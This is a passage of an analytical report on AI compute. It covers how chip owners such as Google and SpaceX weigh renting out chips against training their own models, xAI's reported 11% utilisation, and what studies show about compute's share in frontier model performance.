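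Google makes something like this comparison explicitly. Ashkenazi said in March 2026 that her team estimates what compute would yield in Search, in Cloud or in long-term projects such as Waymo's self-driving cars. The team tracks the results and moves capacity if demand differs from what it expected. Google can do this fairly easily because its own businesses mostly run on TPUs, which it can shift from one use to another. She treated frontier models as a separate layer that supports the whole company, which suggests that Google does not judge them only by their direct revenue.

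In October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in a podcast interview that DeepMind's frontier research gets priority for the company's compute. He described this as "forgoing short-term revenues" but did not say how much revenue or how many chips were involved (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026). According to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, his reasons are that a company at the frontier sees new abilities early, can prepare for them, and can use its best model to help develop the next one. In terms of the formula, he thinks V is much larger than the sales of the model itself.

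SemiAnalysis described the balance of power differently, judging in August 2026 that Kurian had "likely just won a major internal political battle" for more control over how Google allocates compute. This account and Pichai's could both be true, since DeepMind may get what it needs for Gemini first while Cloud wins most arguments about the rest. Pichai had a reason to stress DeepMind's priority because he was answering claims that Google had given up on the frontier, and SemiAnalysis presented its view as likely rather than certain. The figure of just over half for Cloud is better evidence than either account and is consistent with both.

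Investors sometimes prefer that a company rent out its chips rather than use them itself. On 1 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell spare computing capacity. Meta's shares rose by more than 10%, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026), while those of the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell by 10.8% and 12.4%. Part of Meta's rise may have been relief after a poor half-year for the stock. A week later, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). If Meta goes ahead, its laboratory will have to compete with paying customers for computing capacity, as DeepMind already does.

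### Contracts, guarantees and loans

An owner that has rented out its chips cannot freely take them back when it decides to train a model. Rental contracts commonly run for about five years, so an owner that changes its mind in the first year must wait several years or pay a large penalty.

Customers have already contracted for much of Google's future capacity. Google Cloud's backlog, the value of contracted work not yet recorded as revenue, grew from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $514 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that quarter's revenue of $24.8 billion, Google would need more than five years to work through the backlog. It will take less time than that because revenue is growing quickly. Part of the backlog is also unrelated to AI chips.

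Breaking a contract costs the owner most when chips are scarce, because the customer could not easily replace them and would have reason to demand heavy compensation. Pichai said that Google's current supply reflects decisions he made in 2024, and that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to secure capacity for 2027. Scarcity also raises rents, so B and R tend to rise together, and both give the owner reason to keep renting out the chips.

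Compute can still change hands. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers may buy out compute that other customers are using, and SpaceX decided to lease rivals many of the chips it had been using itself. Long contracts slow these shifts, especially for an owner that wants to start training.

Some owners also have a stake in the rental business because they guarantee other companies' leases. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, reports that Google has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. Google does this to help sell its TPUs. It must pay if the companies leasing the data centres cannot, so it has a direct interest in those companies finding enough work for the chips.

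Debt can have a similar effect. Epoch AI points out that a technology company may own a data centre outright and still have pledged it as security for a loan. A company as rich as Alphabet, which held $126.8 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, could repay such a loan from other income. A small cloud company that relies on rent to repay its loans has much less freedom to spend a year training a model that may earn nothing. The special-purpose vehicle that bought chips for Anthropic's use in June 2026 is an extreme case, since it was created to lease out those chips.

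### State-backed fleets

Governments may want chips for reasons other than profit, such as scientific research or independence from foreign suppliers. Nvidia calls computing projects "sovereign AI" when governments outside the United States support them in their national interest. Sales to these projects made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025. But companies appear to own most of the chips in these projects, so many of the owners face the same choice as other companies between renting out their chips and using them to train models.

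Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists Germany's JUPITER, a public research supercomputer, among the largest known clusters of Nvidia chips as of July 2026. JUPITER has 23,536 GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. That is more than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, so JUPITER has enough hardware for a run of that size, but it has only about a twenty-sixth of the compute that SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. A research supercomputer also has many users. Epoch AI notes that organisations such as the US national laboratories use their large clusters for both traditional scientific computing and AI research.

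Argonne National Laboratory in the United States is due to get two much larger systems, Solstice and Equinox, with 110,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips between them. A Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the two systems would have over a third of SpaceXAI's December 2025 compute. They would be large enough for a public laboratory to make a serious attempt at a large model. Whether Argonne makes one depends on how much computing time its managers are willing to take from other scientists, and for how long.

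The largest state-backed chip totals are still mostly plans. HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, has announced up to 600,000 Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. If it installs them all, it will have more compute than Anthropic was using in December 2025. South Korea has a national programme for 260,000 Blackwell chips. Of the chips on Air Street Press's list that combine Blackwell processors with Nvidia's Grace processor, just under 5% were in operation in July 2026, and about 80% had only been announced. Chips can't train models until they are installed, so HUMAIN's announced total is very weak evidence of what Saudi Arabia can build today.

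Lists of this kind also make states' share of compute look larger than it is. Public supercomputing centres usually publish exact chip counts, while outsiders have to estimate private fleets, which are much bigger and harder to observe. No state owns any of the five developers with the most compute. There is little evidence so far on whether a state could train a leading model, because the public machines in operation are small by 2026 standards and the large ones are unfinished.

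### Owners that choose not to train, and owners that cannot

An owner may choose to rent out all its chips because it lacks the ability to train a leading model. In the worked example, the newcomer with a 5% chance of success rented out its chips because it expected to fail. An outsider who sees only the rental contract can't tell whether the owner lacks the ability or has found a better use for its money. Oracle and CoreWeave both rent out all their chips, so neither should be counted as having tried and failed to train a leading model.

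Outsiders can learn more about a company's ability if it tries to train a frontier model than if it doesn't, provided they know roughly how much compute it used. They don't know this for the laboratories inside Microsoft and Amazon. If either produced a weak model, outsiders couldn't tell whether the laboratory lacked chips or know-how. The parent company could fix a chip shortage with one decision, but not a lack of know-how.

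Meta's record since late 2025 is a better test. Its chief executive announced the aim in advance, promised the laboratory ample compute and spent heavily on researchers, so if its models disappointed, a lack of will would be a poor explanation. An analyst could still argue that recommendation systems used too many of the chips, and the range in Epoch AI's estimate is too wide to rule that out.

Idle chips would be even stronger evidence. They earn no rent, so an owner that wants a leading model gives up almost nothing by training on them. If they stay idle for a long time while the owner says it wants such a model, high rents and binding contracts cannot explain why it doesn't use them to train one. The analyst then has to check whether the chips have power, fast connections and working software before concluding that the people are the problem.

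## From installed chips to useful computation: SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired one of the world's largest collections of AI chips when it took over xAI in February 2026. Musk had founded xAI to compete with OpenAI, and xAI had amassed the chips to train its own leading models. Three months after the takeover, SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor. An internal memo suggests xAI had been getting unusually little training computation from each chip.

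### How chips produce training computation

The computation in a training run is the product of four numbers:

C = N × P × u × t

N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. The remaining factor, u, is the model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak speed used for computation the model needs.

Engineers calculate MFU from how fast a model processes its training text. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 400 billion parameters therefore needs about 2.4 trillion FLOP per token. If 10,000 H100s process 1.6 million tokens a second, they perform 3.8 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second. Their peak with 16-bit numbers is 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the MFU is 39%. Chips often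 repeat part of a calculation to save memory, and MFU does not count the repeats.

One H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The table applies the formula at 40% and 11% utilisation.

| | 40% MFU | 11% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Computation from 200,000 H100s in 90 days | 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| H100s needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,500 | 118,000 |
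| Days for 200,000 H100s to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 73 | 266 |

An outsider who knows only that a company has 100,000 H100s can't tell whether it could reach 10^26 FLOP, a figure that appears in some AI laws, within three months.

The number format matters when comparing MFU figures. An H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer that trains in 16-bit at 22% of the 16-bit peak would get 11% if it divided by the 8-bit peak.

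### What lowers the result

If slow installation makes half of the 200,000 chips in the example start 30 days late, the run loses a sixth of its chip time. The run also loses time to failures, because one faulty chip can halt a large run, and engineers then have to restart it from the last saved copy. If failures stop the run for a tenth of the remaining time, the two losses together reduce the total at 40% MFU from 6.2 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. New hardware can be especially troublesome. Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that Nvidia's GB200 system was unreliable, partly because of downtime from the backplane that connects the chips in a rack.

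The network matters because a large run divides one calculation among tens of thousands of chips, which exchange results at every step and must wait for the slowest. Slow connections lengthen every step, as do older chips working alongside newer ones. These problems hardly arise on a handful of chips. In *xAI and 10X Training*, Costello (2026) reports more than 80% MFU for the training software of his company, Ceramic, based on results from a small model on eight chips. For companies that train on tens of thousands of chips, even half of that is a good result.

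Chips also stand idle between experiments. The Information, a technology news site, describes training as "bursty", meaning that researchers use many chips at once, then few while they study the results and decide what to try next. These gaps do not affect the MFU of any single run, but they lower the figure if a company averages MFU over its whole fleet, because that average reflects both how fast the chips train and how often they are training. A fleet that trains at 40% MFU for just over a quarter of the time averages 11%.

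### Colossus and the rise of Grok

Musk launched xAI in March 2023, aiming to build "the most powerful AI in the world", according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*. His co-founders included experienced researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading laboratories. The company's main product is Grok, a family of language models and a chatbot that runs on them.

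In 2024 xAI converted a closed appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. It installed 100,000 H100s in 122 days and doubled that number in about 92 more, according to Measured AI, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. It saved time by reusing industrial buildings and, at its later sites, by generating its own electricity from gas. By early 2026 it had three data centres near the Tennessee-Mississippi border, with a total of about 770,000 chips.

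xAI reached the frontier in July 2025, 28 months after its founding, when it released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the model took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and long listed it as the largest known training run. Most developers keep such figures secret, so there may have been larger runs. In independent tests at its release, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first in its overall index, and the ARC Prize Foundation measured a score of about 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, nearly twice the best previous result from a commercial model.

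xAI probably trained Grok 4 with an MFU well above 11%. If the first 100,000 chips began work in July 2024 and the second 100,000 three months later, Colossus had supplied at most about 64 million chip-days by the time Grok 4 came out. At 11%, Grok 4 alone would have needed 53 million chip-days, leaving little for experiments, failed runs and the chatbot's users. This argument is only suggestive, because outside estimates of training computation are often based on an assumed utilisation rate.

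Some well-informed observers expected xAI to go further. In an article about the second Colossus data centre, SemiAnalysis wrote that xAI's unusual approach to reinforcement learning might let it overtake OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Departures and the 11% memo

Fortune reported that by March 2026, nine of Musk's eleven xAI co-founders had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers. Work paused on Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job, after its leader left within weeks of his appointment. Musk described the exits as part of a planned reorganisation and wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around". Michael Nicolls, an executive from SpaceX's satellite business who became xAI's president, told staff in a memo that the company was "clearly behind", according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*.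 The departures may have set xAI back, but researchers also tend to leave companies that are already falling behind, so the timing does not show which came first.

The Information reported that spring that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. The company had about 500,000 Nvidia chips at the time. A researcher at a rival firm said that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%, but thought 11% was extremely low. If the figure applies to the whole fleet, xAI was getting as much training computation from 500,000 chips as a company at 40% would get from 137,500.

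The figure comes from one anonymous source, covers only a few weeks, and has several possible causes. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* noted that it was unclear how much of it was due to a lack of work for the chips and how much to poor performance. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026), a short summary of The Information's reporting, lists intermittent training and delays in synchronising tens of thousands of chips. Reinforcement learning may also have contributed. During reinforcement learning, a model writes out many attempts at a problem, and for each token, the chips spend much of their time fetching the model's parameters from memory while their arithmetic units sit idle. A company that does a lot of reinforcement learning will therefore show a lower MFU than an equally competent company that mostly trains on existing text.

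There are also signs of a software problem. According to gentic.news' *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU*, SemiAnalysis reported that xAI's training software had reached less than 10% MFU and that the company had replaced it with its own framework. An AI system wrote that summary, so it deserves little weight by itself, but Costello was also responding to claims that SpaceX was rewriting its software to train ten times as fast. A tenfold gain from about 10% MFU would require almost perfect utilisation, which no large run comes close to. A rise from 11% to 40% would be more realistic, and across 500,000 chips it would add as much computation as 1.3 million more chips running at 11%.

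MFU doesn't measure whether the computation was worth doing. A training run on poor data can have a high MFU. Engineers can also raise the figure by having the model process more text between updates. This keeps the chips busier, but beyond a certain point the model learns less from each token. Staff may also manipulate the numbers. According to ypyl's summary, teams at xAI reran completed tests to report better usage. Developers also differ in how much model performance they get from the same amount of useful computation. A low MFU therefore shows at most that a developer had less training computation than its chip count suggests.

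### Renting to competitors

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, the original data centre, and some of the newer chips in Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, according to SpaceX's stock-market listing prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. In June SpaceX agreed to rent Google about 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029 for $920 million a month. Reflection AI, Ioannis Antonoglou's start-up, agreed to pay $150 million a month.

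These prices are high. Anthropic's works out to about $5.30 per chip-hour. Google's is higher, at about $11.50, perhaps because Google is getting newer chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the new cloud agreements already brought in $1.6 billion of the AI division's $2.56 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The contracts signed that quarter represent $14.1 billion in contracted sales, far less than the monthly prices would add up to by 2029, presumably because customers can leave early.

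SpaceX is unusual among owners that rent out chips because the short notice period lets it recover most of its own within months. Musk said of the chips he rented to Anthropic that "we might need it back at some point", but SpaceX then rented out more. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times investigation, cites Anthropic's prospectus in reporting that the two companies signed and amended several agreements between May and October. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity in December 2026, and up to $120.5 billion in total by 2029. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can again leave with 90 days' notice.

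SpaceX told investors that it could supply its customers and still have "sufficient capacity" for its own models, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. But SpaceX also told investors that, for complex reasoning, "compute is directly correlated with the quality of intelligence". If that is right, renting so many chips to Anthropic and Google holds back Grok and helps its competitors.

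### Cursor and the later Grok models

While SpaceX was renting out chips, it was trying to obtain the expertise it lacked, especially in programming. "Grok is currently behind in coding," Musk said in March 2026. xAI had hired two senior employees from Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. Futurism's *Back to One* relays a Financial Times report that staff worried about the quality of Grok's training data. In April SpaceX gave Cursor access to Colossus 2 in exchange for data and intellectual property. It also announced that it might buy Cursor for $60 billion. Peers, in *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI*, took this as a sign that xAI could not catch up by itself.

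SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and paid in shares. The price was nearly three times the $20.4 billion that SpaceX's AI division had spent on chips, buildings and other equipment from the start of 2025 to March 2026. Cursor also brought customers and revenue, so SpaceX was not paying only for know-how. Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to a report by The Information summarised in *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026).

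Grok 4.5, the first model SpaceX trained with Cursor, came out in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.7 followed in September, with a new base model (the model produced by the first phase of training) and harder tasks in reinforcement learning. In the company's test results, Grok 4.7 did better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on legal work and chip design, but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). In the same results, it cost less per task on a programming test than Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

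These results are weaker evidence than the independent tests of Grok 4 in 2025. SpaceX chose and ran the tests, and its subsidiary Cursor designed the programming test. SpaceX also set its rivals' models to modes that put quality ahead of economy, which tilted the cost comparison in Grok's favour. But a model that beats recent leading models in some comparisons and loses to them in others is probably months rather than years behind the frontier, so SpaceX may still count as a frontier developer. SpaceX told investors in May that it was training Grok 5, but in September its most capable released model was Grok 4.7.

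The New York Times reported on 23 November 2026 that Musk had told SpaceX employees that they were behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and that renting chips to competitors would bring a better return than using them all for SpaceX's own products. In August he had briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He required some of the engineers to justify their chip use every week and warned that he might fire anyone who wasted chips. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, adds that he pressed technical staff to focus more on revenue per chip than on test scores.

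SpaceX also narrowed its own researchers' work. It ended a tutoring programme and moved staff from its Digital Optimus project to Grok's core functions. It laid off about 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Meanwhile, it announced plans to spend $74 billion on new data centres in Texas and Arizona. The cuts could help Grok by freeing people and chips for the main model, so they do not show that SpaceX has given up on developing frontier models.

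### Why SpaceX rents out its chips

One explanation is that SpaceX made a sensible deal for chips it no longer needed. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company had planned to train its best models across all three data centres together. But Colossus 1 is some miles from the other two, and its ageing network made the connection too slow. The site also held several generations of chips, while the newer sites were more uniform. SpaceX decided to rent it out and keep newer chips for itself. Anthropic wanted capacity mainly for inference, which needs much less coordination between chips than training does, so Colossus 1 was worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

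Mixed chips explain less of xAI's low MFU than some accounts claim. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, who blamed the low MFU largely on the combination of 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. But an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, and a GB200 chip is about 2.5 times as fast. If every GB200 had slowed to the speed of an H100, Colossus 1 would have lost 12% of its total speed, which would lower an MFU of 40% to about 35%. Mixed hardware also causes other problems because engineers have to tune software for each type of chip, but xAI could have avoided most of them by running separate jobs on each type. The 11% figure also seems to describe xAI's chips in general, and Colossus 1 held fewer than half of them.

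Colossus 1 could be used for training, since xAI had trained Grok 4 before the other two data centres opened. Old chips also account for only part of the rentals. Of the 325,000 chips in Anthropic's original contract, about 100,000 were in Colossus 2, where Reflection AI also rents some of the newest chips. Including Google's 110,000 chips, the May and June contracts covered well over half of the 770,000 chips in the three data centres.

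Weak demand for Grok is another possible reason. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Axios that Colossus 1 had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". About 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features in March 2026, compared with roughly a billion for ChatGPT. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* describes the rental to Anthropic as "monetizing dormant capacity". Low demand would explain why SpaceX had chips to spare, but a developer trying to catch up could have used them for research.

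SpaceX evidently expected the value of research on those chips (V) to be less than the rent (R). Rents were high, and SpaceX had reason to want revenue at once because it was about to list its shares. Poor utilisation also lowers V. At 11% MFU, an hour on a chip produces little more than a quarter of the training computation it would produce at 40%. Musk combined the two reasons in a message to his engineers, saying he wanted to sell compute because the company's own products could not compete.

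Lack of ability is therefore probably a large part of the explanation. Musk may have exaggerated to motivate his staff, but Nicolls gave a similar assessment. Both did so even though they had reason to sound confident around the time of the listing. xAI had already shown that it could train a leading model, so SpaceX seems to have lacked the ability to keep up with the leaders. Because its rivals were improving quickly, it could have fallen behind without getting any worse.

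The case partly contradicts what the theory of absorptive capacity would predict. xAI reached the frontier in a little over two years, which suggests that experienced individuals carry much of the necessary know-how with them and that a great deal of compute lets them apply it quickly. The theory also suggested that newcomers would learn to operate chips before they learned to do good research. But xAI produced an excellent model in 2025 and was struggling with utilisation a year later, when it had several times as many chips. *Elon Musk Replaces Executives Over SpaceX AI Data Center Reliability Issues*, an unsigned news summary, reports that Musk also replaced several senior executives after persistent engineering faults at the data centres in Tennessee and Mississippi. Suppliers can help a newcomer install 100,000 chips in a few months, but keeping several times that number productive appears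 to be a separate skill, which xAI had not mastered when it had the chips.

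## From computation to a leading model: what compute explains and what it leaves out

A company can keep all its chips busy and still train a poor model. Before a large run begins, the developer must choose a recipe: the model's design, the mix of training data, the order of the training phases and many settings. Mistakes are expensive because a run on 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $4.8 million a day. The value of a stock of chips depends on how much of a model's quality comes from the amount of computation and how much comes from the recipe.

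### What a developer needs besides chips

Developers find recipes mostly by experiment. They train small models, change one thing at a time, measure how performance improves as the models grow, and extrapolate to the size they intend to build. These trends, called scaling laws, are regular enough to plan by. But some changes that help a small model don't help a large one, so developers must retest promising changes at larger sizes.

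They also need data. Most developers can collect text from the internet, but cleaning it and choosing the right mix takes skill, and many now add text written by other models. Reinforcement learning requires training environments, which are collections of tasks, such as repairing faulty software, with a program that checks whether the model succeeded. User feedback is another source of data, but a chip owner without a popular AI product doesn't have it. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models may pull ahead by training directly on this feedback.

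Finally, a large training run needs people who have managed one before and can tell a passing fault from a run that is going wrong. Employers look for this experience. Epoch AI's study of Chinese AI vacancies found one advertisement from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that gave priority to candidates who had worked on large-scale training.

### Experiments take most of the research compute

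In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three developers divided their spending on compute for research and development (R&D). A minority went to final training runs, which produce the released models. The rest paid for experiments, machine-written training data, basic research and models that were never released.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
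|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting the estimated computation behind each released model into chip-hours, at plausible utilisation rates, and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. The results are rough. Leaving out MiniMax's video models, for instance, cuts the final runs' share of its spending from 22.6% to about 12%. The shares also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments usually get less computation out of each chip-hour than final runs do. But final runs would have to cost several times the estimates to make up most of the spending at OpenAI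 or Z.ai.

Know-how and compute can partly replace each other in experiments. Suppose a final training run takes 10 units of compute, and a good team spends 90 units on experiments, one in ten of which yields an improvement. A team that succeeds only once in forty tries needs 360 units to find the same improvements, or 370 in total. A chip owner with that lower success rate would need 3.7 times the good team's compute just to match it.

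A team that already knew the recipe would need only the 10 units for the final run. Denain and Wu reasoned that if followers can copy what works, they should skip many experiments and put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, at least when its video models are included, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but these two followers evidently still had to do a great deal of their own experimenting.

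### The regression on 809 models

The most detailed statistical evidence on compute comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted one equation to all of them:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

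Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side converts the score to log-odds, a scale that accounts for each extra point being harder to gain near 100%. The model's training computation, c, is six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. The term δ depends on when the model came out and captures progress that all developers share. The term ν is the developer's own effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, and ε is whatever makes an individual model better or worse than the other terms predict.

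The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times the computation raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would lift a model from 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by β gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in computation. Shared progress between the first and last periods was 0.69, equivalent to 7.5 times the computation (10 to the power 0.69/0.79).

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Developer effects explain 14%, shared progress about 7%, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. Mertens and colleagues put the developers' share at 14–18% in their summary, though it reaches 34% in one of the narrower samples.

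Their best-known result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation. For the top-scoring model of a period, they added up the terms of the equation and calculated compute's share of the total. That share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B in 2023 and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Between those two models, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and the difference between the two developers 0.3. The individual-model term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected from its compute.

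Compute dominates this comparison because it grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, far more than anything else in the data. Frontier developers differ much less in compute at any one time. In December 2025, OpenAI used 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five large American developers. Under the equation, tripling the computation would raise a score of 70% to only 77%.

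Individual models vary more than that, even within one company. After adjusting for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile from the same developer. That difference would raise a score from 70% to 89%. Some of it reflects specialised models that do badly on a general test, and some must be error in the data. Still, compute is much better at explaining why the best models of 2025 beat those of 2023 than at explaining which of several developers with ample compute has the best model.

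### Microsoft's factor of 60

Microsoft had one of the highest developer effects, though it was not a frontier developer. Its factor of 60.5 means that its models needed about a sixtieth of the computation that small developers' models needed to reach the same score.

Small developers are easy to outperform, and the same calculation gives other leading companies an advantage over them too. The estimated factor is about 10 for OpenAI and about 9 for Anthropic, although both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no advantage. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the large models of major developers, Microsoft's estimate was in the middle of the range, close to Google's and below OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

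Microsoft's high efficiency factor comes from small models, mainly its Phi series. Efficiency multiplies the computation a developer uses, so a small run can still fall far short of a large one. With a factor of 60, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP performs like a small developer's model trained on 6 × 10^25, while GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10^27 by the estimate in the data. Skill with small models also does not guarantee equal skill with large ones, because developers can repeat and refine a small run many more times than a large one.

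The equation also omits the computation behind other models that a developer draws on. For example, Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text written by stronger models. Nvidia's factor of about 61 has a similar weakness. One of its models, Minitron 4B, is a cut-down version of a larger Nvidia model, but the data include only the computation used to derive it from the larger one. Some of a developer's apparent efficiency therefore comes from earlier computation, its own or another developer's, that was not counted.

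### Weak points in the data

The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate that is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 and may well be too high. If the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, compute would still account for about 2.1 of the 2.5-point rise, so the main result would hold.

To check this problem, they repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the top model. Compute again appeared to be the largest contributor, but this result is less reassuring because they put DeepSeek-V3's training computation at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further. Their formula probably counted all of V3's parameters, although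 only about one in eighteen is active for any token. With Epoch AI's figure, compute would account for less than a third of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. The same error would understate DeepSeek's efficiency, so the study's estimate that it is only 2.3 times as efficient as a small developer is probably too low.

The study relies mainly on one benchmark. In a second analysis, which used difficult mathematics problems, compute accounted for a slightly smaller share at the frontier (73–75%), and differences between models from the same company were much larger, 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the computation used while answering. With those models included, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained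 the largest factor.

The data end in March 2025, and reasoning models have since become standard. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation. Epoch AI expected that growth to resume with GPT-6, so the interruption may be temporary.

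The data cover only released models, which is their most serious limitation for judging chip owners. A company that owned a million chips and trained nothing would not appear, and neither would one that abandoned a failed run. Regressing scores on computation can therefore show what more computation does for companies that finish and publish models, but not what share of chip owners could do so.

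### The case that compute dominates

Epoch AI's essay makes the strongest argument that compute decides who leads. In 2025, most Chinese companies and most developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute that year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay examines whether developers with so much less compute could catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or learning from the leaders' models. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps those developers more than the leaders, because a tenfold gap stays the same when both become twice as efficient.

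Developers short of compute have a strong reason to invent efficient methods, and DeepSeek has produced several. But testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some methods save more in larger runs. The leaders can also pay for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google, which both have abundant compute, developed many of the most important innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models.

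Developers can often copy an advance quickly. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Leaders can also copy their rivals, most easily when those rivals publish both their methods and their models.

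Epoch AI considers learning from the leaders' models the most promising of the three, and guesses that it lets a company get several times more out of its compute. It concludes that this would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it, and that compute is "the biggest factor for which companies can compete at the capabilities frontier". It calls its evidence limited and does not rule out that a breakthrough could change this conclusion. The leaders may gain a further advantage because they can use more copies of better models to speed up their research.

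The argument is persuasive for the companies it discusses, all of which already have teams that train competitive models. In the argument, a developer's compute includes any it can use, not just what it owns, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic count as compute-rich.

### Being able to train and coming first

Compute can explain much of the ranking among capable developers even if it doesn't explain which actors are capable. An actor's chance of building a leading model is the product of three probabilities: that it commits its chips to the attempt, that it can then carry out a competent large run, and that a competent run of that size reaches the frontier. Mertens and colleagues and Epoch AI provide evidence mainly about the third. More compute raises that probability a great deal, but if either of the other two is near zero, the actor's overall chance is also near zero.

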